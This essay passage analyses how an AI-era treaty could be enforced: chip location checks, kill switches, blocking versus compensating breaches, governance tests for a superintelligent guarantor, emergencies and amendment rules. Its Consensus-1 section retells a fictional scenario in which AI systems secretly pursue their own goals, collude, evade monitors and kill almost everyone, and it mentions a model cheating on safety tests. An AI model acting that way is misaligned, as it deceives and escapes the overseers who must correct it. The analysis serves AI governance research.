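So far, governments have mostly argued about locating chips, to stop smugglers from evading American export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the best-known method, which uses trusted servers at known locations. A server sends a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because they can only delay the reply, not speed it up.

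Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected remote disabling in 2025 after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in the H20, a chip approved for sale to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company said its products had no kill switches and never would. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a single built-in control would be a gift to hackers, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

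Nvidia has since developed optional software that estimates where a chip is, and China's cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could serve as back doors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In late 2026 the company said it would require some specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking tool, and that the US Commerce Department could audit their chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is roughly half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate.

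American legislators want to go further. A House committee approved a bill on location checks in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). The industry's trade association called the requirements of one such bill, the Chip Security Act, untested and potentially unworkable. But one of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In mid-November the Senate was considering adding the Act to the annual defence bill, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports. The Act would reveal where chips are without allowing anyone to disable them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

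There is little practical experience to go on. In the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) finds no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling chips after sale because of an export violation.

These measures would give one government information and perhaps, later, an off-switch. A treaty would have to give China equal access and control. If Chinese regulators object to a tool that only estimates location, they are unlikely to accept an off-switch to which Americans hold all the keys. An open design and shared keys would answer the complaint about hidden controls. Reber's worry about hackers would remain, because anyone who stole enough keys, or disrupted the supply of licences for long enough, could stop a country's AI systems.

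### Consensus-1

Shared control protects A and B only if the parties that share it are independent. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a case in which they are not. By 2029 the United States and China each depend on a superintelligence that secretly pursues its own goals. The two systems propose a peace agreement and together design a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Under international monitoring, the countries replace their old AI systems with it. But Consensus-1 serves a bargain between its two designers, and after waiting until people trust it, it kills almost everyone in 2030.

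In the story, monitors can confirm that both sides have installed the agreed system, but not what goals it has. Having the countries check each other's work does not help, because the experts on both sides are AI systems with a reason to collude. A shutdown that needed two signatures could fail in the same way if both signers relied on such systems for advice.

A later scenario in the same fictional world ends less violently. In it, Consensus-1 runs on special chips that can run nothing else, and it faithfully enforces a public arms control treaty. It also enforces a secret agreement that leaves three quarters of the resources in space to two AI systems with goals of their own. Observers who checked only whether it enforced the treaty would therefore not have discovered the secret agreement.

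The writers chose these endings, so neither is evidence of how likely such a betrayal is, but the stories show why it matters where a guarantor's power comes from. A guarantor that can only send reports would have to acquire weapons or computers before it could take over, whereas Consensus-1 receives the computers as part of its job. A and B could reduce the danger by leaving simple tasks, such as counting operations, to programs that people can read and check.

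### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Even a guarantor that sincerely tried to do its job might be impossible to oversee. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines this problem for a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking treaty compliance. Humans would have the power to override it, and its role would need regular renewal.

Rost mainly argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. For example, legislators can supervise a central bank because they and their economists can tell whether it is meeting its inflation target. If none of them could follow the bank's work at all, its published explanations, its testimony and the threat of dismissal would all lose their value.

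| Test | Question | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face consequences? | Fails for now; may improve with technology |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved; may improve with technology |
| Non-domination | Do people have real control over its power to interfere? | Fails; needs new political theory |
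| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels cannot? | Fails; better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Fails; better design may help |

Rost does not compare blocking with remedies, but the tests can be used to do so. Blocking does worse on corrigibility. If A and B lost confidence in a guarantor that only verified compliance, they could switch it off and lose only information. If their chips needed its licences to run, switching it off would also stop the chips, unless someone else could sign the licences. A and B might then tolerate a bad guarantor because replacing it would be too disruptive, and the regular renewal that Rost requires would be a weak safeguard.

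A guarantor that blocks breaches is also harder to hold to account. After a breach, people can examine what A did, what harm followed and whether the remedy was fair. When the guarantor stops a run because it thinks the model would have been dangerous, nobody finds out whether it was right. A fixed cap largely avoids this problem, because people need only check whether the run was about to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

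The test of legitimacy can favour blocking because a guarantor can block breaches by enforcing a numerical limit, which anyone can understand. To award compensation, it has to estimate what would have happened without the breach, and a guarantor far more capable than its overseers might do so in a way that no human could follow. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot yet inspect, which better tools may fix, from reasoning they could not understand even with full access. Only the second is a permanent obstacle, and a guarantor that applies a simple rule can avoid both.

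Non-domination depends on what the guarantor could do, even if it never does it. A system that can turn off a country's computers fails this standard by design. One that can only pay out a $200 million deposit has much less power over A, but a guarantor that answers breaches with military force could be worse than either.

The limits on the guarantor's role may also erode. Rost expects governments to hand a successful system more tasks, a crisis to push it beyond its mandate, and unclear boundaries to give it excuses to expand. Control over chips would make this easy, because a software update could turn a training cap into a rule about almost any other computation. Dividing the tasks among separate guarantors would help, and would also keep one failure from bringing down the whole system. Rost likewise suggests several AI systems that check one another, though Consensus-1 illustrates what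 happens if they cooperate instead.

One objection is that these tests come from democratic theory, so a system that by definition exceeds human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which shows that they are not rigged in general, but not that they are fair to a superintelligence. Rost also rejects any proposal that fails even one test, while admitting that no existing institution passes all six perfectly. The tests are therefore more useful for comparing guarantors than for ruling them out, and they favour giving the job to the least capable system that can do it.

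## Mistakes, emergencies and changed circumstances

Even a simple, well-supervised guarantor will sometimes stop work that the treaty allows. It may also enforce a rule correctly when everyone would have been better off if A had broken it. If A can break the rule and answer for it later, a court or another state can look at what happened and excuse the breach. But if the guarantor blocks the breach, A has to be excused before it can act.

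### Lawful work stopped by mistake

Suppose A and B run a million large computing jobs a year, and ten of them violate the treaty. The guarantor catches all ten but also misclassifies 0.1 percent of the lawful jobs. It therefore stops

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

lawful jobs to catch ten violations, so about 99 percent of the jobs it stops are innocent. For even half of them to be violations, the error rate would have to fall to one in 100,000.

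If each innocent job uses a thousand chips and waits three days for a review, the mistakes waste 72 million chip-hours a year. At $2 an hour, that is $144 million, or $14.4 million for each violation caught. A and B would pay that to stop a dangerous training run, but not to stop a breach that would cost B $1 million.

A guarantor that only responds to breaches could use the same detector and make the same mistakes. Both the thousand lawful jobs and the ten violations would continue while it checked them. If a violation takes weeks to become dangerous, it is better to check first and stop the job only if the suspicion is confirmed.

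A numerical cap would cause far fewer of these errors. If the count of operations could be off by 1 percent either way, the chips would have to stop at a reading of 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP to be sure of staying under the cap. At worst, that would end a lawful 29-day run about 14 hours early, and a developer could plan for it.

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the American law professor Michael Rich considers a similar margin of error in a device to prevent drunk driving, which the US government and carmakers began developing in 2008. The device would measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, and the car would not run if the level was above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. The designers wanted it to be accurate to within 0.0003, so a cut-off of 0.0797 would stop every driver over the limit but also a few just under it.

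Rich accepts those mistakes because even a legal amount of alcohol makes driving more dangerous, and a driver whose car won't start has not been convicted of anything. Courts traditionally prefer freeing ten guilty people to convicting one innocent person, but Rich thinks a device that only prevents an act can reasonably stop some innocent people in order to miss fewer guilty ones.

A breakdown is worse, because it can strand a sober person who needs to see a doctor. Rich argues that a hearing before each refusal would defeat the purpose of the device, so drivers should be able to seek a remedy afterwards, using the device's records. A and B could likewise have the guarantor record its reasons for every block, and compensate the owner from a shared fund if the block was wrong.

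The car device is still not ready, as the American road safety agency, NHTSA, told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *NHTSA tells US Congress advanced impaired driving detection tech isn't ready*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year, counting both drivers wrongly stopped and impaired drivers let through. The agency knew of no technology that came close to the accuracy needed. Most treaty rules would be harder to check than the legal alcohol limit, which is a single number.

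Frequent mistakes could also destroy support for the whole system. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required that new cars not start unless the driver wore a seatbelt. The public objected so strongly that Congress banned the requirement.

### Emergencies

A device that never makes a mistake can still do harm. Rich gives the examples of a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters a closed port to escape a storm. Prosecutors often ignore such offences, and courts can excuse them under the defence of necessity.

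International law has a narrow version of this defence. Under the International Law Commission's articles, A could plead necessity only if breaking the treaty was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of B or of the international community. A could not plead necessity if it had contributed to the emergency, or if the treaty ruled the plea out. A successful plea would excuse A only while the emergency lasted, and A might still have to pay for B's losses.

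Suppose an epidemic breaks out in A, and A's scientists want to design a vaccine with a model that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap. The danger is clearly grave and imminent. But B could reply that A should first try existing models, or ask for permission. The plea would also fail if the new model seriously endangered B, or if the virus had escaped from one of A's own laboratories.

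Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube case and lost. The judges accepted that its environmental worries concerned an essential interest, but found that the danger was uncertain and not imminent in 1989, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. They added that Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

No chip could apply this test by counting operations, so someone would have to judge A's plea. Today a state usually acts first and defends itself later, when the judges know more about the emergency. Hungary received its judgment eight years after it stopped work. If the guarantor blocked the vaccine run, A would need a decision while people were dying and the evidence was still poor, and a slow decision would be as bad as a refusal.

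A and B could build in an emergency override, but A might abuse it. Suppose the override would save 10,000 lives in one real epidemic, but would also let A use one false emergency to train a model with a 0.1 percent chance of killing 100 million people. The expected loss from the false emergency is 100,000 lives, so the override does more harm than good. For a rule that is less dangerous to break, such as A's promise of computing time to B's scientists, an override would probably do more good than harm.

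Rich considers an override for the car device that would alert the police whenever someone used it. He rejects it because drunk drivers would overuse it, sober ones would face a long police check, and the police would have much more work. The last objection matters much less for a treaty with a few parties, who could investigate every use. They could also limit what the override permits. For example, A might be allowed to train the vaccine model only at a monitored site with B's inspectors present, and be required to delete it once the vaccine was ready.

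Rich also sees an advantage in having no override. Without one, a man whose wife is about to give birth would have a good reason to stay sober. Similarly, if A knew that it could not exceed the cap in an epidemic, it would have more reason to prepare vaccine tools that stay within the cap.

A guarantor that prevented invasions would face harder emergencies. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asks who could intervene if a state began a genocide against a regional minority that then tried to secede. The essay includes genocide among the catastrophes the night watchman should prevent, so the system would presumably intervene itself. But it would have to decide when a brutal crackdown had become a genocide, and if it decided too late, no other state could intervene.

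### When the world changes

An emergency ends, but a lasting change can make a rule useless or harmful. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, or use this rule to escape a treaty that fixes a border.

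Hungary also made this argument, pointing to the end of communism, the project's declining economic value, and new knowledge about the environment. The judges replied that these changes had not radically transformed what the parties had to do, and that the treaty itself allowed them to adjust the project. They said the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

This doctrine would do little for a training cap, because everyone can foresee the change most likely to make the cap obsolete. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the cap would be far too loose. The cap might instead become needlessly strict if safety research went very well, but the parties presumably hoped for that when they signed.

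The cap might even speed up the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. Rich warns that people who cannot commit one offence may switch to another; for example, some drivers might replace alcohol with other drugs. Similarly, developers who cannot use more computation will have a stronger reason to look for better algorithms.

### What disobedience is good for

Domestic laws also become outdated, and people often soften them by not enforcing or obeying them strictly. The internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, argues that the limits of the law have been flexible because police and prosecutors use discretion and some people live as outlaws. When software enforces a rule, much of that flexibility disappears.

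Zittrain's main example is a patent dispute over television recorders. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing machines in its customers' homes. EchoStar could do this through a routine software update. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote. AI chips that needed regular updates would expose their owners to the same kind of order.

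In *(Im)Perfect Enforcement* (2010), the legal scholar Ryan Calo summarises Zittrain's warning that perfect enforcement may lock in mistakes, discourage creativity and upset the balance between governments and citizens. Calo also cites Lawrence Lessig, another internet law scholar, who warns that civil disobedience is impossible if nobody can commit the offence. Rosa Parks could not have defied segregation on a bus that physically kept her from the front, and Henry David Thoreau could not have refused to pay a tax that the government took straight from his wages.

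Disobedience can also reveal that a law is not working. Calo describes the American ban on alcohol, which many people ignored despite enormous efforts to enforce it. An official commission reported on the failure, and repeal followed soon after. A few years later, a doctor learned that a chemical used in rubber production made workers ill when they drank alcohol. If the government had known about the chemical earlier and put it in the water supply, people might have stopped drinking alcohol without agreeing that they should.

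Courts, too, often need someone to break a law before they can strike it down. Rich points out that Virginia's ban on interracial marriage fell only after Mildred and Richard Loving challenged their convictions for violating it. If a machine prevents the offence, there is no trial, and people may not know that the government took the choice away from them.

The argument from civil disobedience is fairly weak for states that agreed to a treaty. A helped to write the cap and can propose changes to it, while Rosa Parks had no comparable say in the law she broke. If the treaty gives a court or arbitrator the job of interpreting it, A can also ask for a ruling without breaking the treaty first.

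Zittrain's warning about fixed mistakes applies more strongly to states, because they often adapt treaties by departing from the text together. The United Nations Charter requires the "concurring votes" of all five permanent members for important Security Council decisions. Yet the Council has long passed resolutions when a permanent member abstained, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971. A machine that enforced the text literally would have rejected those resolutions and prevented the more workable practice from developing.

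Lessig's warning is also stronger for people who never agreed to the treaty. A's government may have signed without consulting its citizens, or may not be a democracy at all. It could persuade B to accept a rule that stops dissidents from running a certain model, and the dissidents could neither vote on the treaty nor defy it. They might not even know why their computer would not run the model. At a minimum, the chips should display the rule they are enforcing, and someone other than A's government should hear complaints.

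A third state, C, could be in a similar position. The treaty does not bind C, but C may have to buy chips with the rules built in. C could refuse, but if every advanced chip had the same rules, this would mean giving up advanced AI.

### Changing the rules inside the chips

If nobody can break the rules, A and B need a way to correct bad ones. Aarne and Petrie consider several options for FlexHEG chips, starting with a requirement that every approver sign any change. The approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs, and the one least worried about risk would decide when the rules became stricter.

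Suppose five approvers would accept at most a 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 percent chance of catastrophe, respectively, from a new type of model. If all five must sign a ban, it will pass only when the estimated risk exceeds 5 percent. If three signatures are enough, it will pass when the risk exceeds 1 percent. Adding approvers slows decisions and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a very high risk. But smaller states may not join without a say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could share one signature.

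Majority voting makes it easier to tighten the rules, but the majority could use it to force a leading AI state to share its technology. A state is safe from this only if it has enough votes to block a change by itself. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state needs four to block it, because with three the others would still have seven. Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, which is one too few. States that do not know who will lead in AI might still prefer majority voting as a check on whoever does.

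Expiry dates force owners to update. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that engineers can fix faults quickly. But if the approvers cannot agree on the next version, every chip could lock. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the lock could cause this deliberately by refusing to sign.

One solution is to let some of the approvers extend the current version, but this creates another way to cheat. Suppose a single signature is enough for an extension, and all the approvers agree to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. A publicly signs the new version and secretly signs a three-month extension of the old one. A's thousand chips cannot detect that a newer version exists, so they keep following the old one and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

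Requiring a majority for extensions would make this harder, but with three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and demand concessions from the third. The chips could instead prove which version they are running, but A might move some to a secret site and claim to have lost them in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a secure device that cannot approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

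The parties could also do without expiry and punish owners who failed to prove they had updated. If the chips allowed owners to return to an earlier version, A could update, show B the proof and then switch back. If the chips prevented this, A could delay its own update until B had installed the new rules, so that for a while only A would be able to break them.

A guaranteed baseline of permitted computing would make a failed negotiation less damaging, because small jobs and approved models would still run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the approvers could even see a veto as desirable if it stopped only research chips, because development would then need the consent of every major state while hospitals and businesses carried on. But a state could then halt AI research altogether by refusing to sign anything, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept an indefinite halt.

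The baseline could also become dangerous over time. Suppose it always lets owners use clusters of 16 H100s. One such cluster would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold each year, after four years the same cluster could train a model as capable as that five-year run would have produced in about 22 days. An approved model could turn out to have a dangerous use, and no one could withdraw it if owners had a permanent right to run it.

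The last option is a ratchet that only allows the rules to become looser. Aarne and Petrie note that the parties could create one by making updates optional, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Nobody would have to fear an abusive new rule. But the parties could not force owners to fix a security flaw, and could not add a restriction when they discovered a new danger.

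A ratchet makes the most sense if the first rules are very strict. After a serious AI accident, for example, states might ban all large computations on new chips and then add exceptions for work they knew to be safe. But every exception would be permanent. If they granted 50, each with a 1 percent chance of being a dangerous mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40 percent.

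The parties might want to forbid only certain kinds of future rule, such as those that favour one state. Aarne and Petrie consider this technically difficult, partly because an unfair advantage is hard to define precisely enough for a chip to detect.

### A bad clause that never lapses

A badly designed amendment procedure does more damage if the enforcer never weakens. Human institutions often stop enforcing bad rules because their leaders die, their supporters lose interest or a rival overthrows them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that this need not happen to an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

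AI systems do not age, and the institution could keep copies of them in many places. If they did all its essential work and shared its goals, it would not depend on soldiers who might join a coup. Error-correcting software could preserve the institution's goals exactly. If one system's values seemed to drift, the institution could start a copy with the original values and have it judge a difficult case, or take a majority vote among many copies.

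The essay concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. One goal it might pursue is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to a treaty guarantor's job. The essay argues only that such a lasting institution is feasible, not that it is likely, and assumes that developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. It expresses less confidence that an institution could prevent every kind of drift than that it could store its goals accurately.

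Suppose a bad clause costs the parties $1 billion a year. If people enforce it and it has a 5 percent chance of falling out of use each year, it will last 20 years on average and cost $20 billion. If an AI guarantor reduces that chance to 0.1 percent, the clause will last 1,000 years on average and cost $1 trillion. A good clause becomes more valuable for the same reason, so the parties should put much more effort into telling good clauses from bad ones before they sign.

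They might also lock in a clause without deciding to. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can become more stable gradually, starting with enough protection for a few decades and adding more later. It also suggests that people might set up central enforcement of international agreements just to survive a period of very fast change. Once that enforcement was in place, making it last far longer could take little extra effort.

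The essay suggests an acceptable form of stability, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A treaty's guarantor should therefore protect the amendment procedure at least as carefully as the rules.

The night-watchman proposal would let a consensus of the major powers amend the system's duties or retire it. The proposal advises against naming the United States and China in this procedure, because they may not be major powers in 100 years. This is sensible but would be difficult with FlexHEG chips, because manufacturers would build the approvers' public keys into each device during assembly.

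States can also disappear, as Czechoslovakia did when it split in two in 1993. If it had held one of the keys needed for a unanimous change, its successors would have had to agree on who inherited the key. If they had lost the key, nobody could have changed the rules on the existing chips again. The treaty should therefore specify how to replace an approver, and the parties should test the procedure while all the approvers still exist.

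### Bargaining when war is impossible

A state that cannot break a treaty also loses a bargaining tool. One reply to the night-watchman essay points out that the possibility of war as a last resort shapes how states negotiate today. If a guarantor makes war impossible, the outcome of negotiations will depend heavily on what happens instead when states fail to agree.

Suppose A and B both want a mineral deposit in space worth 100. If they fought over it, A would have a 70 percent chance of winning, and the war would cost each side 20. A would expect to gain 70 − 20 = 50 from fighting, and B would expect 30 − 20 = 10. A peaceful agreement would therefore have to give A at least 50 and B at least 10.

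| If A and B cannot agree | A's share under an agreement |
|---|---|
| They fight | 50 to 90 |
| Nobody may use the deposit | 0 to 100 |
| B keeps the deposit because it arrived first | None, unless A buys it |

A's army is equally strong in every row, but it helps A in the negotiation only if A can use it. The change would protect weaker states, which is much of the appeal of banning war. But A might refuse to appoint a guarantor if it expected to be better off without one.

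The commenter thinks that keeping existing property rights, without war, would be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but sees no similar solution for unowned resources. The night-watchman essay proposes stopping states from claiming parts of space too early and leaving the final division to wiser people later. The commenter warns that postponing the division may not be possible, because the major powers might want to settle difficult questions about the fallback before they accept the guarantor.

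The same problem can arise under an ordinary treaty. If the training cap becomes pointless but still protects B's industry from competition, B has little reason to change it. B would have to negotiate if A could threaten to leave, but if A can neither leave nor break the treaty, B can demand almost anything in return for agreeing to a change.

The essay also proposes that the night watchman prevent "underhanded" tactics such as extortion. Another commenter objects that most negotiation relies on leverage of some kind. A guarantor with this power would have to decide which threats were fair, and could end up settling disputes that A and B never asked it to judge.

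### Who can use flexibility

Flexibility is more useful to powerful states, which can more easily claim an emergency when a treaty is merely inconvenient and ignore anyone who disagrees. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing national security. A WTO panel rejected that justification in 2022, and the United States said it would keep the tariffs anyway. A small country that used the same excuse could expect its larger trading partners to retaliate until it gave way.

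Exit clauses can have a similar effect. Many arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In 2002, after giving six months' notice, the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. Every party has the same legal right to leave, but doing so is much easier for a state that does not depend on the others for trade or protection.

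Equal treatment is a strong argument for blocking. Rich notes that police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue, sometimes because of race or politics, while a device treats everyone equally. A small state may gladly give up its right to plead an emergency if a large one must do the same. The bargain is fair only if the large state holds no keys that exempt it.

The parties can allow exceptions without letting the strongest state decide when they apply. They could list the permitted exceptions in advance, set the same conditions for everyone, and give the decision to a body on which the state asking for an exception has no vote. They could also exempt every party whenever they exempt one. If A received permission for a vaccine run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, B could do a run of the same size, so A would gain little military advantage from inventing an epidemic. Exempting everyone would work well for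 a rule that mainly preserves the balance between A and B, but if the run itself were dangerous, this would permit a second dangerous run.

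## Choosing a method for each treaty obligation

A and B can choose a method for each treaty obligation, so the guarantor could block breaches of some and remedy breaches of others.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a mixture of this kind as a compromise for AI development, in which chips would block only the most dangerous training and states would respond to the test results of other powerful models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also varies the method, by the size of the training run. Its technical body can exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the cap, as long as it oversees the run.

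Domestic law mixes methods too, and Shavell sees this variety as a sign that different harms call for different means of deterrence.

### Comparing expected losses

To compare legal methods, Shavell takes the benefits people get from their acts and subtracts the harm they do and the cost of enforcing the law. A and B could make a similar comparison for each obligation by adding up the expected losses, meaning the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability:

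Loss from blocking = W + C + G + V

Loss from remedies = U + R + M

- W is the value of lawful actions that the guarantor wrongly stops.
- C is the cost of monitoring and control.
- G is the expected harm from abuse of the guarantor's power to block, over and above the danger from a guarantor that can only respond.
- V is the harm from violations that get through the block, after any repair.
- U is the harm that compensation and other remedies leave unrepaired.
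- R is the cost of responding, including investigations, hearings and sanctions.
- M is the cost of monitoring without control.

The first example, the training cap, uses invented numbers. A catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a guarantor that only responds to breaches would leave a 0.1 percent chance of one each year, so the expected unrepaired harm is $100 billion a year. Blocking would prevent nine catastrophes in ten, but it would add a 0.02 percent chance each year that someone uses the guarantor to seize power permanently, which A and B consider as bad as a catastrophe.

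Now suppose A has also promised not to charge tariffs on B's cars. The guarantor could block a breach by controlling A's customs computers. Without a block, there is an even chance each year of a breach that costs B $200 million. The expected harm is therefore $100 million a year, and compensation covers 90 percent of it. A block would stop nine breaches in ten, but it would also create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone misuses the guarantor's control to disrupt A's trade, at a cost of $10 billion.

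| Expected loss | Training cap ($ billion a year) | Tariff promise ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| W: lawful actions stopped | 2 | 10 |
| C: monitoring and control | 20 | 15 |
| G: abuse | 20 | 10 |
| V: violations that get through | 10 | 1 |
| Total for blocking | 52 | 36 |
| U: unrepaired harm | 100 | 10 |
| R: response | 1 | 3 |
| M: monitoring | 10 | 2 |
| Total for remedies | 111 | 15 |

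With these numbers, A and B should block breaches of the cap and accept compensation for tariffs.

The first result would hold even if a catastrophe were twice as bad, as long as a permanent seizure of power were still just as bad as the catastrophe. Blocking is better mainly because it removes 0.09 percentage points of one risk and adds only 0.02 points of the other. If the yearly chance of abuse were above 0.079 percent, remedies would be better. Nobody can estimate this chance that precisely, so the comparison is more useful for showing A and B what they would have to believe to prefer each method than for choosing one.

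The second result depends on whether A pays. If compensation covered less than two thirds of B's losses, blocking would be better even for tariffs.

The comparison leaves out whatever A gains from a breach, which Shavell's measure would count. Counting it would make remedies look better whenever keeping a promise had become very burdensome for A.

### Duties to act

Blocking a breach is usually easier when a treaty forbids A to do something than when it requires A to act. Computer scientists have studied this difference in programs that monitor a system and stop it before it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish between actions that a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

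One example is a rule that nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until the time has passed. Another rule requires the system to deliver something within three units of a request. A monitor that can only stop the system cannot enforce this rule, because the deadline will still pass without a delivery after the system stops.

Similarly, suppose A must report any serious AI incident within 72 hours. If A missed the deadline, the guarantor could switch off every chip in A, but that would not produce the report.

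Drafters can sometimes turn a duty into a prohibition. For example, A's duty to share test results could become a ban on deploying a model until A has shared its results. The guarantor could then block the deployment. This works only if A wants to deploy the model, so A could still withhold the results for a model it had abandoned after a frightening test.

The guarantor could also perform the duty itself. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* shows that monitors that can do more than stop a program can enforce some rules that require something good to happen. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) describe mechanisms that work out from the rule which action is due and carry it out through the system's existing functions before a breach occurs. A guarantor with access to A's bank account could likewise pay A's debts on time. But it could then act in A's name as well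 as stop A, which increases the risk of abuse.

### Four obligations

| Obligation | Method favoured | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training runs below a cap | Blocking | Abuse of the guarantor is more likely than A and B assume |
| Do not invade | Remedy, with a rapid response | A guarantor can stop armies without being able to rule |
| Share AI profits | Remedy, paid from a deposit | A becomes too powerful for anyone to collect |
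| Report incidents | Remedy, with penalties for hiding them | Software can recognise and report every incident |

Blocking suits the training cap because chips can count operations and a breach may be impossible to repair. The guarantor would still need a rapid response for hidden chips that lack the blocking mechanism. Remedies could be better if the cap were far enough below the dangerous level to give the guarantor plenty of time to act after a breach, or if a one-sided failure seemed likely.

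An invasion also does irreparable harm, since nobody can compensate the dead. But a guarantor able to stop any army could probably conquer any state, so the expected harm from abuse would be very high. Controls inside the weapons would be less dangerous but are far from ready. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be hard for a chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. They suggest that developers might train AI-controlled drones to refuse offensive actions, but call this one of their most speculative ideas. Such a drone would have to determine, for example, whether a strike on enemy territory still counted as defence.

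For now, the guarantor would do better to watch for troops gathering, warn other states, and organise a response that makes A withdraw and pay compensation if it attacks. If A could conquer B before anyone responded, that would be inadequate, and both states would have a much stronger reason to accept the dangers of a guarantor that blocks invasions.

Profit sharing is a much easier case. Suppose A owes B 1 percent of its $500 billion in AI profits and does not pay. The guarantor can repair nearly all of the harm by taking the missing $5 billion, plus interest, from A's deposit. To prevent the breach, it might have to stop A's chips until A paid, which could close hospitals over an accounting dispute. Such disputes would probably be common, because companies can move profits around on paper. A share of revenue would be easier to check.

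Aarne and Petrie consider a similar rule for sharing AI models, under which chips would not deploy a new model until other states had received it. They think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, and that states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, perhaps with a market price for access. If B fears that AI will make A too powerful to sue or sanction, B should ask for something in advance, such as shares in A's AI companies, while A still needs B's agreement.

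The duty to report incidents is harder to enforce. An incident might be a model's sophisticated attempt to cheat on its safety tests, and A may be the only state that knows about it. The treaty has to make hiding the incident cost A more than reporting it. If hiding it saves A $20 million and the guarantor discovers a quarter of hidden incidents, the penalty must be above $80 million. An honest report should carry no penalty, since a penalty would give A another reason to hide the incident.

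B might also disbelieve a true report. Aarne and Petrie point out that a rival could see an unverified warning as a trick to make it too cautious, so they suggest that data centres keep verifiable records of their work. If software could recognise every incident in those records, A's computers could send the reports automatically and A could no longer hide any incidents. Scher and colleagues combine methods for illegal training runs. A state that discovers one must report and halt it, and can resume it only with approval.

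### Halts, delays and compensation

The guarantor will often have to intervene before it knows whether an action is a breach. It could halt the action temporarily while it reviews the evidence. Courts do something similar with injunctions, which Shavell says usually follow behaviour that suggests danger.

Temporarily halting a job can make sense on much weaker evidence than cancelling it. Suppose a job on a thousand chips looks suspicious. Halting it for three days would waste $144,000 of computing time at $2 per chip-hour. If the job is lawful, cancelling it would cost A $10 million. If it is a breach, letting it finish would cause $50 million of unrepaired harm. If a review during the halt could determine at little cost whether the job is a breach, halting is better than doing nothing once the chance of a breach exceeds about 0.3 percent. If no review were possible, cancelling the job would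 be better than letting it finish only above about 17 percent.

The treaty must also define when a halt ends. The pauses in the draft by Scher and colleagues have no time limit. A could wait out a fixed limit, but if the halt lasted until the review was complete, B could keep A's chips idle by delaying the review. A and B could solve this by limiting the halt to three days, including any delays caused by others but excluding time when A obstructs the review.

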